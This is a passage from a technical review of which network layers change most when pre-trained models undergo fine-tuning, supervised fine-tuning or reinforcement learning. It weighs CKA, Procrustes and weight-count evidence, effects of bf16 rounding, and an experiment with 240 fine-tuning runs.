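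Davari and colleagues advise reporting several measures rather than CKA alone, and the examples above suggest which to combine. Cosine similarity and mean shift detect rotations and constant signals, Procrustes distance gives more weight to smaller directions, and recomputing everything without the few largest coordinates or the most extreme inputs shows whether those caused the result. A conclusion that holds across all of these checks still needs to be tested against something outside the hidden states. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, offers two ways to do this. One is to check whether pairs of models with less similar hidden states also give less similar predictions. The other is to build groups of models with a known difference and see whether the measure can distinguish them. A researcher studying instruction tuning could, for instance, fine-tune ten copies of a base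 model on medical answers and ten on legal ones, and trust a score at layer 20 only if it tells the two groups apart.

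## Which layers change most when a pre-trained network is trained further?

In most comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the last layers change most. Researchers first saw this in BERT and its relatives, transformers that read a whole text at once and that developers mostly fine-tune to classify text. *What Happens to BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) and *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2022) both report larger changes in the later layers than in the earlier ones. Supervised fine-tuning has the same effect in several current language models. But some image models also change markedly in their early layers, and reinforcement learning seems to alter weights about equally at every depth, or most in the middle.

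### BERT and its relatives

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned the pre-trained models RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a review is positive. They computed CKA only at the marker token at the start of the text. The classifier takes that token's last hidden state as input.

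When Phang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT, the earlier layers still resembled those of the base model. The later layers had low CKA with every layer of the base model, so fine-tuning had not merely moved existing hidden states to a different depth. These later layers resembled one another, as well as the later layers of a second model fine-tuned on the same task with a different random seed. In ALBERT, on one sentence-pair task, the split between earlier and later layers came after roughly the tenth of 24 layers.

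All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes the weights of every layer by the same amount. Yet the fine-tuned model's hidden states stay close to the base model's for roughly the first ten layers and then diverge. Changes build up from layer to layer, so a larger change in the later hidden states does not by itself show that training changed the later layers' weights more.

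CKA itself may also contribute to the sharp boundary. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task pushes the hidden states for the two answers apart. Once this gap is the largest source of variation in a layer, it dominates the CKA score, so the layer will look similar to every other layer dominated by the gap and different from the base model, where the gap doesn't dominate. The low scores could then come from one large new direction, even if the smaller directions barely changed.

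ELECTRA did not show the two groups of layers. On many tasks its later layers differed even from one another, up to the second-to-last layer, and only a few tasks showed the pattern faintly. Phang and colleagues suspect that the pre-training task is responsible. RoBERTa and ALBERT learned to fill in missing words by choosing among thousands of tokens, whereas ELECTRA learned to judge whether each word was the original or a replacement.

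### Supervised fine-tuning in current language models

Zhao and colleagues looked for the pattern in models that generate text. They chose Mistral-7B and OLMo 2, the latter at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, because most other families lack a base model with a matching SFT-only version. Their survey of model families lists OLMo 2 Instruct as a product of SFT alone, but its developers also applied DPO and RL to it and released the SFT checkpoint separately. Zhao and colleagues describe their comparison as base against SFT, which is accurate for OLMo 2 only if they used that separate checkpoint.

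In the 32B model, CKA falls from above 0.98 to about 0.94 after layer 56 of 64. Mean shift rises more abruptly. In a 40-layer model, apparently the 13B one, the average hidden state moves by less than 1 in each of the first 35 layers and by more than 12 at the top. Cosine similarity also drops over the last layers.

Two of these scores could exaggerate the slope. Zhao and colleagues computed CKA without the debiasing correction. The bias raises the middle of the curve more than the end, because in these models the hidden states of the middle layers spread over several times as many directions as those of the last fifth of layers. Mean shift grows with the length of the hidden states, which increases sharply near the output. Cosine similarity has neither problem, and its agreement with the other two scores is the best reason to think the pattern is real.

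Zhao and colleagues also report that the differences were statistically significant across random seeds. But each official checkpoint comes from a single training run, so the test cannot measure how much two SFT runs from the same base would differ.

Some properties of the layers hardly changed during SFT. Zhao and colleagues measured how many directions the hidden states spread over at each layer, and the results for the base and SFT models were almost the same. In both, the number changes quickly after the embedding, stays roughly level through most of the layers, and drops sharply over the last fifth. SFT moved the hidden states near the output, but the compression there was already present in the base model.

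Zhao and colleagues did their own fine-tuning of the models on another dataset and recorded the absolute change in each layer's attention matrices. In the 13B model, this change was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to climb at the midpoint, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The attention weights changed about twice as much at the top as at the bottom, while the average hidden state moved more than twelve times as far. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different training runs, but hidden states would be expected to show the larger difference if changes build up from layer to layer, as they do in ALBERT.

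Across the layers of the 13B model, weight change and cosine similarity have a correlation of −0.79, which Zhao and colleagues take as confirmation that the two are related. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with depth will correlate strongly. A large change also doesn't make a layer the best one to train, since the same study got its best results from tuning middle layers.

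### Image and robot-control models

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared differently pre-trained copies of ViT-B/16, a 12-layer image transformer. They fine-tuned each copy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sketches and other renditions of objects, and used CKA to compare it with its pre-trained version. The deeper layers changed more. The two copies with the largest pre-training sets, LAION-2B (two billion images) and a private OpenAI collection (400 million), changed more than the rest, and the difference was largest in the earlier layers.

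These two models differ from the others in pre-training method as well as in amount of data. They first learned to match images with captions (CLIP), whereas the others learned to assign labels. Hwang and colleagues compared CLIP models pre-trained on different amounts of data, but they measured accuracy rather than changes in each layer. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on related datasets fell by 7.3 points for a model pre-trained on 100 million images and by 33.0 points for one pre-trained on two billion. So the amount of pre-training data probably affects how much fine-tuning disrupts a CLIP model, even if it does not fully explain the early-layer changes.

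Training settings also matter. With the study's standard settings, fine-tuning lowered the performance of the ViT-B/16 pre-trained on LAION-2B by an average of 38.1 points on related datasets. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the drop was 4.8 points. The changes in the early layers may depend on the settings in the same way.

The profile also has an odd spike halfway up, in the sixth layer, where the output of the second feed-forward matrix changed sharply but the output of the first, immediately before it, did not. The spike was larger in models with more pre-training data, so Hwang and colleagues suspected a link with the loss of accuracy. When they froze the second matrix during fine-tuning, the average accuracy loss for the LAION-2B copy grew from 38.1 points to 50.1, so the spike seems to accompany the damage without causing it. A few coordinates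 with very large values could produce such a spike, given how CKA weights directions.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) measures how much finished robot-control models depend on each layer. It studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning a model that already handles images and text. Grant and colleagues set one layer at a time to zero and counted how often the robot still completed its task. In a model called X-VLA, zeroing any layer reduced success from between 88% and 99% to zero. In another, SmolVLA, zeroing a layer in the part that generates movements had a smaller effect: average success fell from 87.6% to 76.5% on one set of tasks and from 41.2% to 19.2% on a harder one. These results do not show where fine-tuning changed the models, since a layer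 can be indispensable because of what it learned in pre-training.

### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Researchers disagree about how many weights RL changes at all, a more basic question than how deep in the network the changes occur. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL and counted a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 86.0% of the weights unchanged in four models. Preference optimisation, which Mukherjee and colleagues also count as RL, left between 76.9% and 96.0% unchanged in six models. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

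By contrast, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, find that about 97.8% of Qwen3-14B's weights changed under RL and under each of two versions of SFT. They conclude that SFT and RL differ in their training objectives, not in how much of the network they update.

Numerical precision causes much of the confusion in this area. Developers commonly release weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight. Near 0.02, for example, the available values are about 0.00012 apart. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, adds each update to it, and rounds the result to bf16 to run the model. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to change by about 0.00006 in the 32-bit copy before its bf16 value changes. RL runs often use a learning rate of around 0.000001, and with Adam, the usual optimiser,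 each update typically moves a weight by no more than about that amount. So about 60 updates have to move the weight in the same direction before a comparison of checkpoints shows any difference in it.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that bf16 generally rounds away a single update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, and that most updates at typical RL learning rates are smaller than that. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *SparseRL-Sync*. On average, one round of RL updates changed 99.5% of the weights in the 32-bit copy, but only 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16), 0.61% in bf16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Over a whole run, small updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy, so more of the bf16 values change.

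The choice of cut-off also distorts the count, but less. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a cut-off of 0.00001 counts some changed weights as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a cut-off a thousand times lower. The share of unchanged weights fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in a third.

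Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoid the problem with a relative test. They count a weight $w$ as unchanged if its new value $\hat w$ satisfies

$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\cdot\max(|w|,|\hat w|)$$

Two different bf16 values differ by more than 1/256 (about 0.004) of the larger one, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value is unchanged. By this count, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in twelve models, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged in three. The lowest RL figures come from models with unusually long training. Changing the threshold can therefore shift the result by as much as 30 percentage points, but it cannot make a model with most of its weights unchanged appear to have 98% of them changed.

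Zhu and colleagues and Bai and colleagues even appear to have examined the same models, a pair of SFT and RL checkpoints that another group had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. In Zhu and colleagues' count, SFT changed 81.2% of the weights and RL changed 31.7%. A comparison at higher precision would push both numbers towards 100%, and this could in principle explain why Bai and colleagues got 97.8%. But other figures in their results do not fit that explanation:

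- The total size of the change is almost the same for all three models, within 1.5%. By Bai and colleagues' own description, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for RL. Rounding affects how many weights appear to change much more than it affects the total size of the change, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large difference.
- Exactly 55.23% of the normalisation weights, which rescale vectors inside the network, changed in every model. These weights are typically close to 1, where bf16 values are at least 0.004 apart. At the RL learning rate, one of them would need about 2,000 updates in the same direction to reach the next value, and the run had about 560. RL should have changed very few of them in bf16 and nearly all of them in 32-bit precision.
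- The number of changed weights appears as 1.44 billion, which is about a tenth of a 14-billion-parameter model. This may be a misprint, or the comparison may have covered only a sample.

Bai and colleagues may have compared all three models with a checkpoint other than the one they were trained from, which would explain the first two points. The same large difference would then appear in every comparison and obscure the effects of SFT and RL. They used both the base and Instruct versions of Qwen3-14B elsewhere in the study. This explanation is only an inference, but until someone reproduces the 97.8% figure for RL, the counts from Mukherjee and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues are better supported. RL moves nearly every weight by a tiny amount, but in the bf16 checkpoints that people download, a large share of the weights keep exactly their original values.

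### What the unchanged weights mean

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret their result to mean that learning happens in a small subnetwork while the rest of the model stays inert. Zhu and colleagues argue that the updates look sparse largely because many changes are too small to show up at the precision used to store the weights. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate in RL. They also cite *RL's Razor*, in which storing the weights in 32-bit precision removed most of the sparsity without improving the model's performance.

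The contrast between RL and SFT is still real, because both usually end up in bf16 and only SFT changes most of the stored values. Zhu and colleagues also compared the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, which doesn't depend on counting rounded values. SFT rotated these directions much more than RL, which barely rotated them. The result held for the Qwen3-14B pair, whose two models perform about equally well at mathematics. However, the learning rates for that pair differed by a factor of 50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of smaller steps.

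The training data also seems to matter, perhaps more than the method. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT left 91.2% of the weights unchanged when the training data was only the good answers from the model's own output. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A model already gives high probability to text that resembles its own output, so learning from such text requires smaller updates.

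The subnetwork is partly the same from one RL run to another. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in the thirteenth layer of five models trained with RL from the same checkpoint, using different data and methods. For two typical runs, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, depending on the matrix. The overlap expected by chance was 37% to 47%.

Before training another model, they rotated the value and output matrices of some layers in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers the updates. The experiment also shows that two networks that compute the same function can have different sets of changed weights after the same training, so the positions of those weights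 do not identify what the model learned.

Mukherjee and colleagues offer another argument for a special subnetwork. They repeated the training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new model matched the original on 94.0% of its weights for DPO, and on 90.5% for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights had not changed in the original training either. If these runs were about as sparse as the released models, the two versions agree on roughly two thirds of the trainable weights for DPO and three fifths for PRIME. The retrained models performed as well as the originals or better. But Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026), in *SliceFine*, found that training a few randomly chosen rows or columns of a network's weight matrices can match full fine-tuning, so a small set of weights can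 be enough for a task without being special.

### Which layers reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly the same share of changed weights in every layer of a DPO model and a PRIME model, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. Hu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that change is widespread, since about 95% of the model's weight matrices and vectors had at least one changed bf16 value in each round of updates. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), however, finds that most of the updates in 7-billion-parameter RL models fall in the intermediate layers.

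Both depth profiles count weights that changed by more than 0.00001, so a difference in threshold does not explain the disagreement. The models differ, and their weights may differ in size. A layer with large weights needs larger updates before its bf16 values change, and the threshold excludes some changes in a layer with many weights below 0.002. Two layers that RL updated by the same amount can therefore have different counts. Zhu and colleagues found that visible RL changes fall on small weights more often than expected by chance. Measuring the size of the changes in 32-bit copies would avoid this problem, but developers usually release only the rounded weights.

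Hidden states can change unevenly even if weight changes are spread evenly across layers. In ALBERT, equal changes to every layer's weights can leave the early hidden states almost intact and transform the late ones.

The table lists the comparisons that break change down by depth.

| Study | Model | Training stage | Metric | Layers that changed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | RoBERTa, ALBERT | Fine-tuning on single tasks | CKA at the classification token | Later layers |
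| Phang and colleagues | ELECTRA | Fine-tuning on single tasks | CKA at the classification token | No clear split between earlier and later layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 32B | SFT | CKA, not debiased | Last 8 of 64 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 40-layer model, apparently OLMo 2 13B | SFT | Mean shift | Last 5 of 40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 13B | Separate fine-tuning run | Absolute change in attention weights | Rises from the midpoint to the last layer |
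| Hwang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, smaller pre-training sets | Fine-tuning on ImageNet-R | CKA | Deeper layers |
| Hwang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B or OpenAI data | Fine-tuning on ImageNet-R | CKA | Deeper layers, with large changes in earlier ones and a spike in layer 6 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | One DPO model, one PRIME model | Preference optimisation, RL | Share of weights changed | None; nearly even |
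| *Sparsity Curse* | 7B language models | RL | Share of weights changed | Intermediate layers |

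## Why do the last layers usually change most?

The last layers may change most because training makes larger updates near the output, where it measures the error. The model may also have to produce a new kind of output, such as a one-word verdict, and the last layers are closest to the choice of words. Those layers may hold features specialised for the old task that don't suit the new one. Or small changes may add up through the network, so that the last layers look most altered even if training altered every layer equally. This accumulation follows from the design of the residual stream, so the other explanations have to account for the change that it doesn't explain.

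### How differences add up

Let $h_\ell$ be the base model's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ everything that layer adds to the residual stream. A tilde marks the same quantities in the further-trained model. Then

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad \tilde h_\ell=\tilde h_{\ell-1}+\tilde f_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1})$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the difference $d_\ell=\tilde h_\ell-h_\ell$:

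$$d_\ell=d_{\ell-1}+\underbrace{\tilde f_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1})-f_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{new weights}}+\underbrace{f_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1})-f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{new input}}$$

The difference at layer $\ell$ is the difference at the layer below plus the difference in what layer $\ell$ adds. If further training edits only layer 1, the weights from layer 2 upwards stay the same, but each of those layers still passes the difference on and responds to it. The edit can therefore show up at every layer above layer 1.

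If layer $\ell$'s response is at most $K_\ell$ times the difference it receives, then $d_\ell$ is at most $1+K_\ell$ times as large as $d_{\ell-1}$. These factors multiply from layer to layer, as *Beyond Logits* (2026) shows for a model running on clean and noisy inputs. With $K_\ell=0.1$ at every layer, a difference that starts at layer 1 of a 32-layer model would be at most $1.1^{31}\approx19$ times as large at the top. *SIEVE* (2026) derives a similar bound and points out that the bound doesn't imply growth, since a layer's response can also shrink the difference.

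Hidden states also get longer with depth. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), their length grows exponentially in several models. If the hidden states and the difference both grow by 10% per layer, the difference stays the same fraction of the hidden states' length. Mean shift would then rise 19-fold, while cosine similarity, CKA and rescaled Procrustes distance would not show a larger change in later layers.

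Further training usually changes every layer, and how much these changes alter the output depends on where the network normalises. Post-norm transformers, such as BERT, normalise the residual stream after each block adds to it. Pre-norm transformers, such as GPT-2 and most current language models, normalise only the copy that each block reads. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) analysed the effect of small random changes to every layer's weights in untrained networks. In a pre-norm network, the stream at layer $i$ is a sum of $i$ contributions of similar size, so layer $i$ supplies about $1/i$ of its variance. For a network of $N$ layers, the variance of the output change therefore grows like $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, which is about 4 for 32 layers. In a post-norm network, it grows in proportion to $N$. Their measurements fitted both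 predictions closely for random changes and less well for real training updates.

Trained networks amplify some disturbances and shrink others. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise after one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the difference relative to the length of the hidden states. Noise of 0.01% grew through to the top layer wherever they added it. Noise of 1% grew when added at an early layer but shrank when added in the middle or later. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance to one token grows over the first few layers, levels off, and shrinks in the last ones. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced single words in BERT's input, and the effect on the hidden states grew with depth except at the last layer. Fine-tuning doesn't push in random directions, so these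 tests are only a rough guide. But they suggest that accumulation can produce a gradual rise and doesn't explain a jump at the very end well.

### Gradients near the output

Training decides how to change each weight from its gradient, the rate at which the error would change if the weight did. It computes gradients from the output downwards:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_{\ell-1}}=(I+J_\ell)^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_\ell}$$

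Here $\mathcal L$ is the error and $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_\ell$. The factors $I+J_\ell$ also carry small differences up through the network. A network that enlarges those differences will therefore tend to enlarge gradients as they pass back down, giving the early layers larger gradients. So the growth that supports the accumulation explanation counts against the gradient explanation.

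Post-norm networks may be an exception. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a theoretical result that their gradients are large near the output at the start of training, while those of pre-norm networks are not. Liu and colleagues partly disagree, finding that gradients do not fade towards the bottom of a post-norm encoder. BERT is this type of transformer.

A larger gradient need not produce a larger update, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels most of the difference between layers. In an 18-layer pre-norm model, Liu and colleagues found uneven gradients but nearly equal updates. However, Adam does not cancel differences in how consistently the updates point in one direction. A hundred equal steps in one direction move a weight about ten times as far as a hundred steps in random directions, so layers with a clearer training signal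 can still end up further from where they began.

The kind of training also affects how evenly the gradient is spread across layers. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) cites earlier work in which 30% of the layers carried over 80% of the gradient signal during SFT. Under GRPO, a common RL method, the 30% of layers with the strongest signal, whatever their depth, carried only 35.7%. Such an even spread would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that weight changes after RL varied little with depth.

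### New outputs and specialised layers

A model that must answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" has to raise the scores of those two tokens, and changing the last hidden state is the most direct way to do this. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two models had similar hidden states at corresponding depths, but on instructions their later layers differed. Both comparisons used the same two models, so differences in their weights alone cannot explain why the results depended on the input. The study suggests that instruction tuning targets what the late layers do, while the early layers parse the text. That would fit a change of output format, but also any other change specific to instructions.

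In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found that the unembedding matrix approached its final weights sooner than the other parts of the model during RL. Tomihari scaled every part's total change to 1, so this result doesn't show how much each part changed.

The last layer is also unusual before any further training. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) found that it moves the hidden state further than the middle layers do in every architecture tested. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the last layer of one Pythia model had low CKA with all the model's other layers. If a layer already adds a lot to the hidden state, a small proportional change in what it adds will be large in absolute terms.

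### A test with 240 fine-tuning runs

In 2026, a researcher set out to separate these explanations with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers. The others were Mamba and RWKV, which process text without standard attention. The runs all used Wikipedia sentences but had different objectives:

- continuing the model's original pre-training task, which is next-token prediction for most of the models and filling in hidden words for BERT and its relatives;
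- filling in hidden spans of text;
- judging whether one sentence follows another (BERT models only);
- SimCSE, which pulls two versions of a sentence's hidden state together and pushes other sentences away;
- Barlow Twins, which makes two versions of a sentence agree while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated.

The researcher then ran 290 mathematical and relational inputs through each model before and after, and compared the hidden states at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way up. The main measures of change were Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA.

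In 189 of the 190 standard runs, a straight line fitted to Procrustes distance against depth slopes upwards. Two of the five standard set-ups favour this result by design, because one lowers the learning rate by 5% with each step down the network and the other freezes the bottom half. The three set-ups without such a design account for 113 of the 189 upward slopes.

The slope can also be upward when an earlier layer changed more than the last one. In eleven of those runs, all on the decoders Pythia-160M and CodeGen-350M, the change peaks before the last layer and then drops by a quarter or more. With SimCSE in the first set-up, for instance, Pythia's Procrustes distance is 0.13 near the bottom, 1.18 at 40% depth and 0.57 at the end, so the line slopes upwards only because the bottom changed so little.

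The frozen runs show accumulation directly. When BERT-base continued its pre-training with its bottom half frozen, the distance still grew from 0.058 to 0.090 between 10% and 40% depth. Those layers' weights had not changed, so the difference presumably came from the embeddings below them. In GPT-2 medium, the distance shrank from 0.091 to 0.016 over the same range of depths. This contrast fits Liu and colleagues' analysis, in which changes accumulate more strongly in post-norm networks like BERT than in pre-norm networks like GPT-2.

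Freezing the lower half of the network also hardly affected how much the top changed. In BERT-base, the distance at the last layer was 0.323 with freezing and 0.330 without it. In GPT-2, it was 0.756 with freezing and 0.795 without it. So in these runs, the large change at the top did not depend on changes to the lower half.

### Giving every layer the same step

To test the gradient explanation, the researcher forced every layer to take equally large steps. The procedure, called the equal-step control, works like this:

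1. Save a copy of all the weights before an update.
2. Let the optimiser make its usual update, $u_\ell$ for layer $\ell$.
3. Measure the length of $u_\ell$ and the length of the layer's old weights, $W_\ell$.
4. Rescale the update so that it is exactly 0.1% as long as the old weights, keeping its direction:

$$W_\ell\leftarrow W_\ell+0.001\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|}\,u_\ell$$

If the last layers change most only because they take larger steps, the upward slope should disappear when all layers take equal steps. The table gives the slope under the first standard set-up and then with equal steps.

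| Model | Original task | Hidden spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| OPT-125M | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.14 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

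The slope remains for every objective in BERT and for every objective except SimCSE in GPT-2 and OPT, but it disappears in Pythia. The researcher links this difference to how the layers are arranged. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the feed-forward block takes the stream as input after attention has added to it, while in Pythia and CodeGen both blocks take the same stream as input in parallel. However, the larger models did not show the same difference. On next-token prediction with equal steps, the slope was 0.10 for OPT-1.3B and back up to 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B. Two sizes per family and one objective are too few to show how size affects the slope.

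It isn't safe to conclude, as the researcher does, that a surviving slope is a sign of real depth structure in the model or that a lost one came from unequal gradients. Equal weight changes at every layer can still produce hidden-state differences that grow with depth, as they did in ALBERT. A surviving slope therefore rules out unequal step sizes as the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish accumulation from specialised late features or new outputs. Giving a layer's old and new weights the same input could help separate these explanations, because it isolates the "new weights" term. Stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, could also help.

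Where the upward slope disappeared, the equal-step control had changed more than the balance between layers. Its step size of 0.1% was meant to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but it often produced far more. When Pythia-160M continued its original task, its Procrustes distance at 40% depth was 0.09 in the standard run and 0.96 with equal steps. For OPT-125M with SimCSE, the distance at 10% depth rose from 0.01 to 1.19, where the maximum is about 1.41. When early layers have changed almost as much as they can, there is little room for later layers to change more. The researcher's explanation for the large early changes is that early layers receive almost no gradient from SimCSE and Barlow Twins in these models, so the control enlarges updates that are mostly noise. Using steps small enough to match the total change in the standard runs would be a fairer test.

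Equal steps also don't guarantee equal total change, because a layer whose steps all point the same way ends up further from its starting weights than one whose steps cancel. A 0.1% change can also affect the network's function a great deal in one layer and hardly at all in another. The researcher notes that a control based on functional impact would take much more compute. The experiment left out instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so it does not directly explain how change varies across the layers of today's chat models.

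### Distance from the original task

The same runs provide some evidence on whether new outputs make change rise more steeply toward the last layers. Before fine-tuning, the researcher computed how each objective would push the hidden states, averaged this push over 64,000 samples, and compared its direction with that of the push from the pre-training task. The *objective distance* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two pushes, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

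In all nine small models, objectives more distant from the original task tended to have steeper slopes. For BERT-base, filling in hidden spans has a distance of 0.03 and an average slope of 0.22, while Barlow Twins and SimCSE have distances of 1.00 and 1.47 and slopes of 0.57 and 0.53. A second distance measure, based on Procrustes, gave the same result in eight of the nine models. But each model contributed only four or five objectives, and BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa are closely related, so the evidence is weaker than nine independent results would be.

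BERT-base's slope was steepest, at 1.09, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows another, and was well above SimCSE's. The researcher traces this to BERT's original output layer for that task, which predicted "yes" for 88% of the pairs when only half were consecutive. The errors were large and nearly all in the same direction, so the size and consistency of the errors seem to matter as well as how different the tasks are.

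Still, the slope was positive even when the models continued training on their original task, averaging 0.26 in BERT-base and 0.47 in GPT-2. The output format didn't change in those runs, so a positive slope doesn't require a new format, though a new format can make it steeper.

### Does the last layer of GPT-2 really take 98% of the change?

The models differ most in how much of the change occurs at the last depth. The researcher summed 1 − CKA over the seven depths and calculated the last depth's share of the total. That share averaged 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M, 56% in CodeGen, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. If every depth had changed equally, it would be 14%.

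Part of the contrast arises because CKA is compressed near 1, so among small changes, a layer that changed three times as much as another counts about nine times as much. Procrustes distance doesn't have this problem. By that measure, the last layer's share in the standard runs that continued the original task is 62% for GPT-2, 56% for OPT and 27% for BERT-base.

Outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with very large values, probably inflate the GPT-2 figure further. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts earlier findings that some coordinates in GPT-2's second-to-last layer reach about 3,000 and dominate standard similarity measures. In models with such large values, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. CKA would then stay close to 1 there even if most other directions changed.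 The experiment's own numbers point the same way. The table pairs runs with nearly equal Procrustes distances, all using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen:

| Run | Depth | Procrustes distance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SimCSE | 75% | 0.297 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 medium, SimCSE | 75% | 0.296 | 0.003 |
| BERT-base, SimCSE | 100% | 0.570 | 0.288 |
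| GPT-2 medium, original task | 100% | 0.574 | 0.323 |

For the same Procrustes distance, the CKA change at 75% depth is 27 times smaller in GPT-2 than in BERT. This difference disappears at the last layer. OPT also differs from BERT in this way below the last layer. Something in the earlier layers of GPT-2 and OPT seems to make CKA understate change, and it is absent from the last-layer measurement.

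A likely reason is the final normalisation. Pre-norm models normalise the stream once more before applying the unembedding matrix, and this step can shrink the outlier coordinates. The experiment used the Hugging Face software library. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) confirmed that the last entry in the library's standard list of GPT-2 hidden states is taken after this step. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents the same for Qwen2 and Llama, where all the entries between the embeddings and the last one are the raw stream. If the researcher used that list, only the last of the seven readings includes the final normalisation. BERT has no such difference at the last layer, because it normalises the stream in every layer.

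This explanation is an inference, and no published check of the 240 runs confirms it. It would also explain why the change falls off in the eleven Pythia and CodeGen runs, since every drop comes between the 90% and 100% readings. But a real late contraction, like the one in *Chaos in reason*, could look the same. Measuring the last layer's output before the final normalisation would settle much of the question, as would leaving out the highest-variance coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) leaves out five of these before computing CKA for GPT-2.

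The final normalisation, which affects only the last reading, cannot explain every late rise in change. In OLMo 2 32B, Zhao and colleagues saw CKA similarity fall over the last eight layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B arrange emotions relative to one another. The mismatch, measured as 1 minus a correlation, was 0.006 at layer 43, 0.088 at layer 44 and 0.176 at layer 45, the last. The jump at layer 44 comes one layer too early for the final normalisation to have caused it.

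## Are the layers that change most the ones that matter?

In most experiments that test this, the layers that change most are not the ones that matter. Supervised fine-tuning changes hidden states most near the output, but the layers a task depends on are often lower, and the best layers to train vary from study to study. The results are hard to compare, partly because a layer can matter in different ways. A finished model may rely on a layer that further training barely changed. A new skill may depend on a change, large or small, that training made to a layer. A layer may also be a good place to train even if ordinary training mostly changes other layers.

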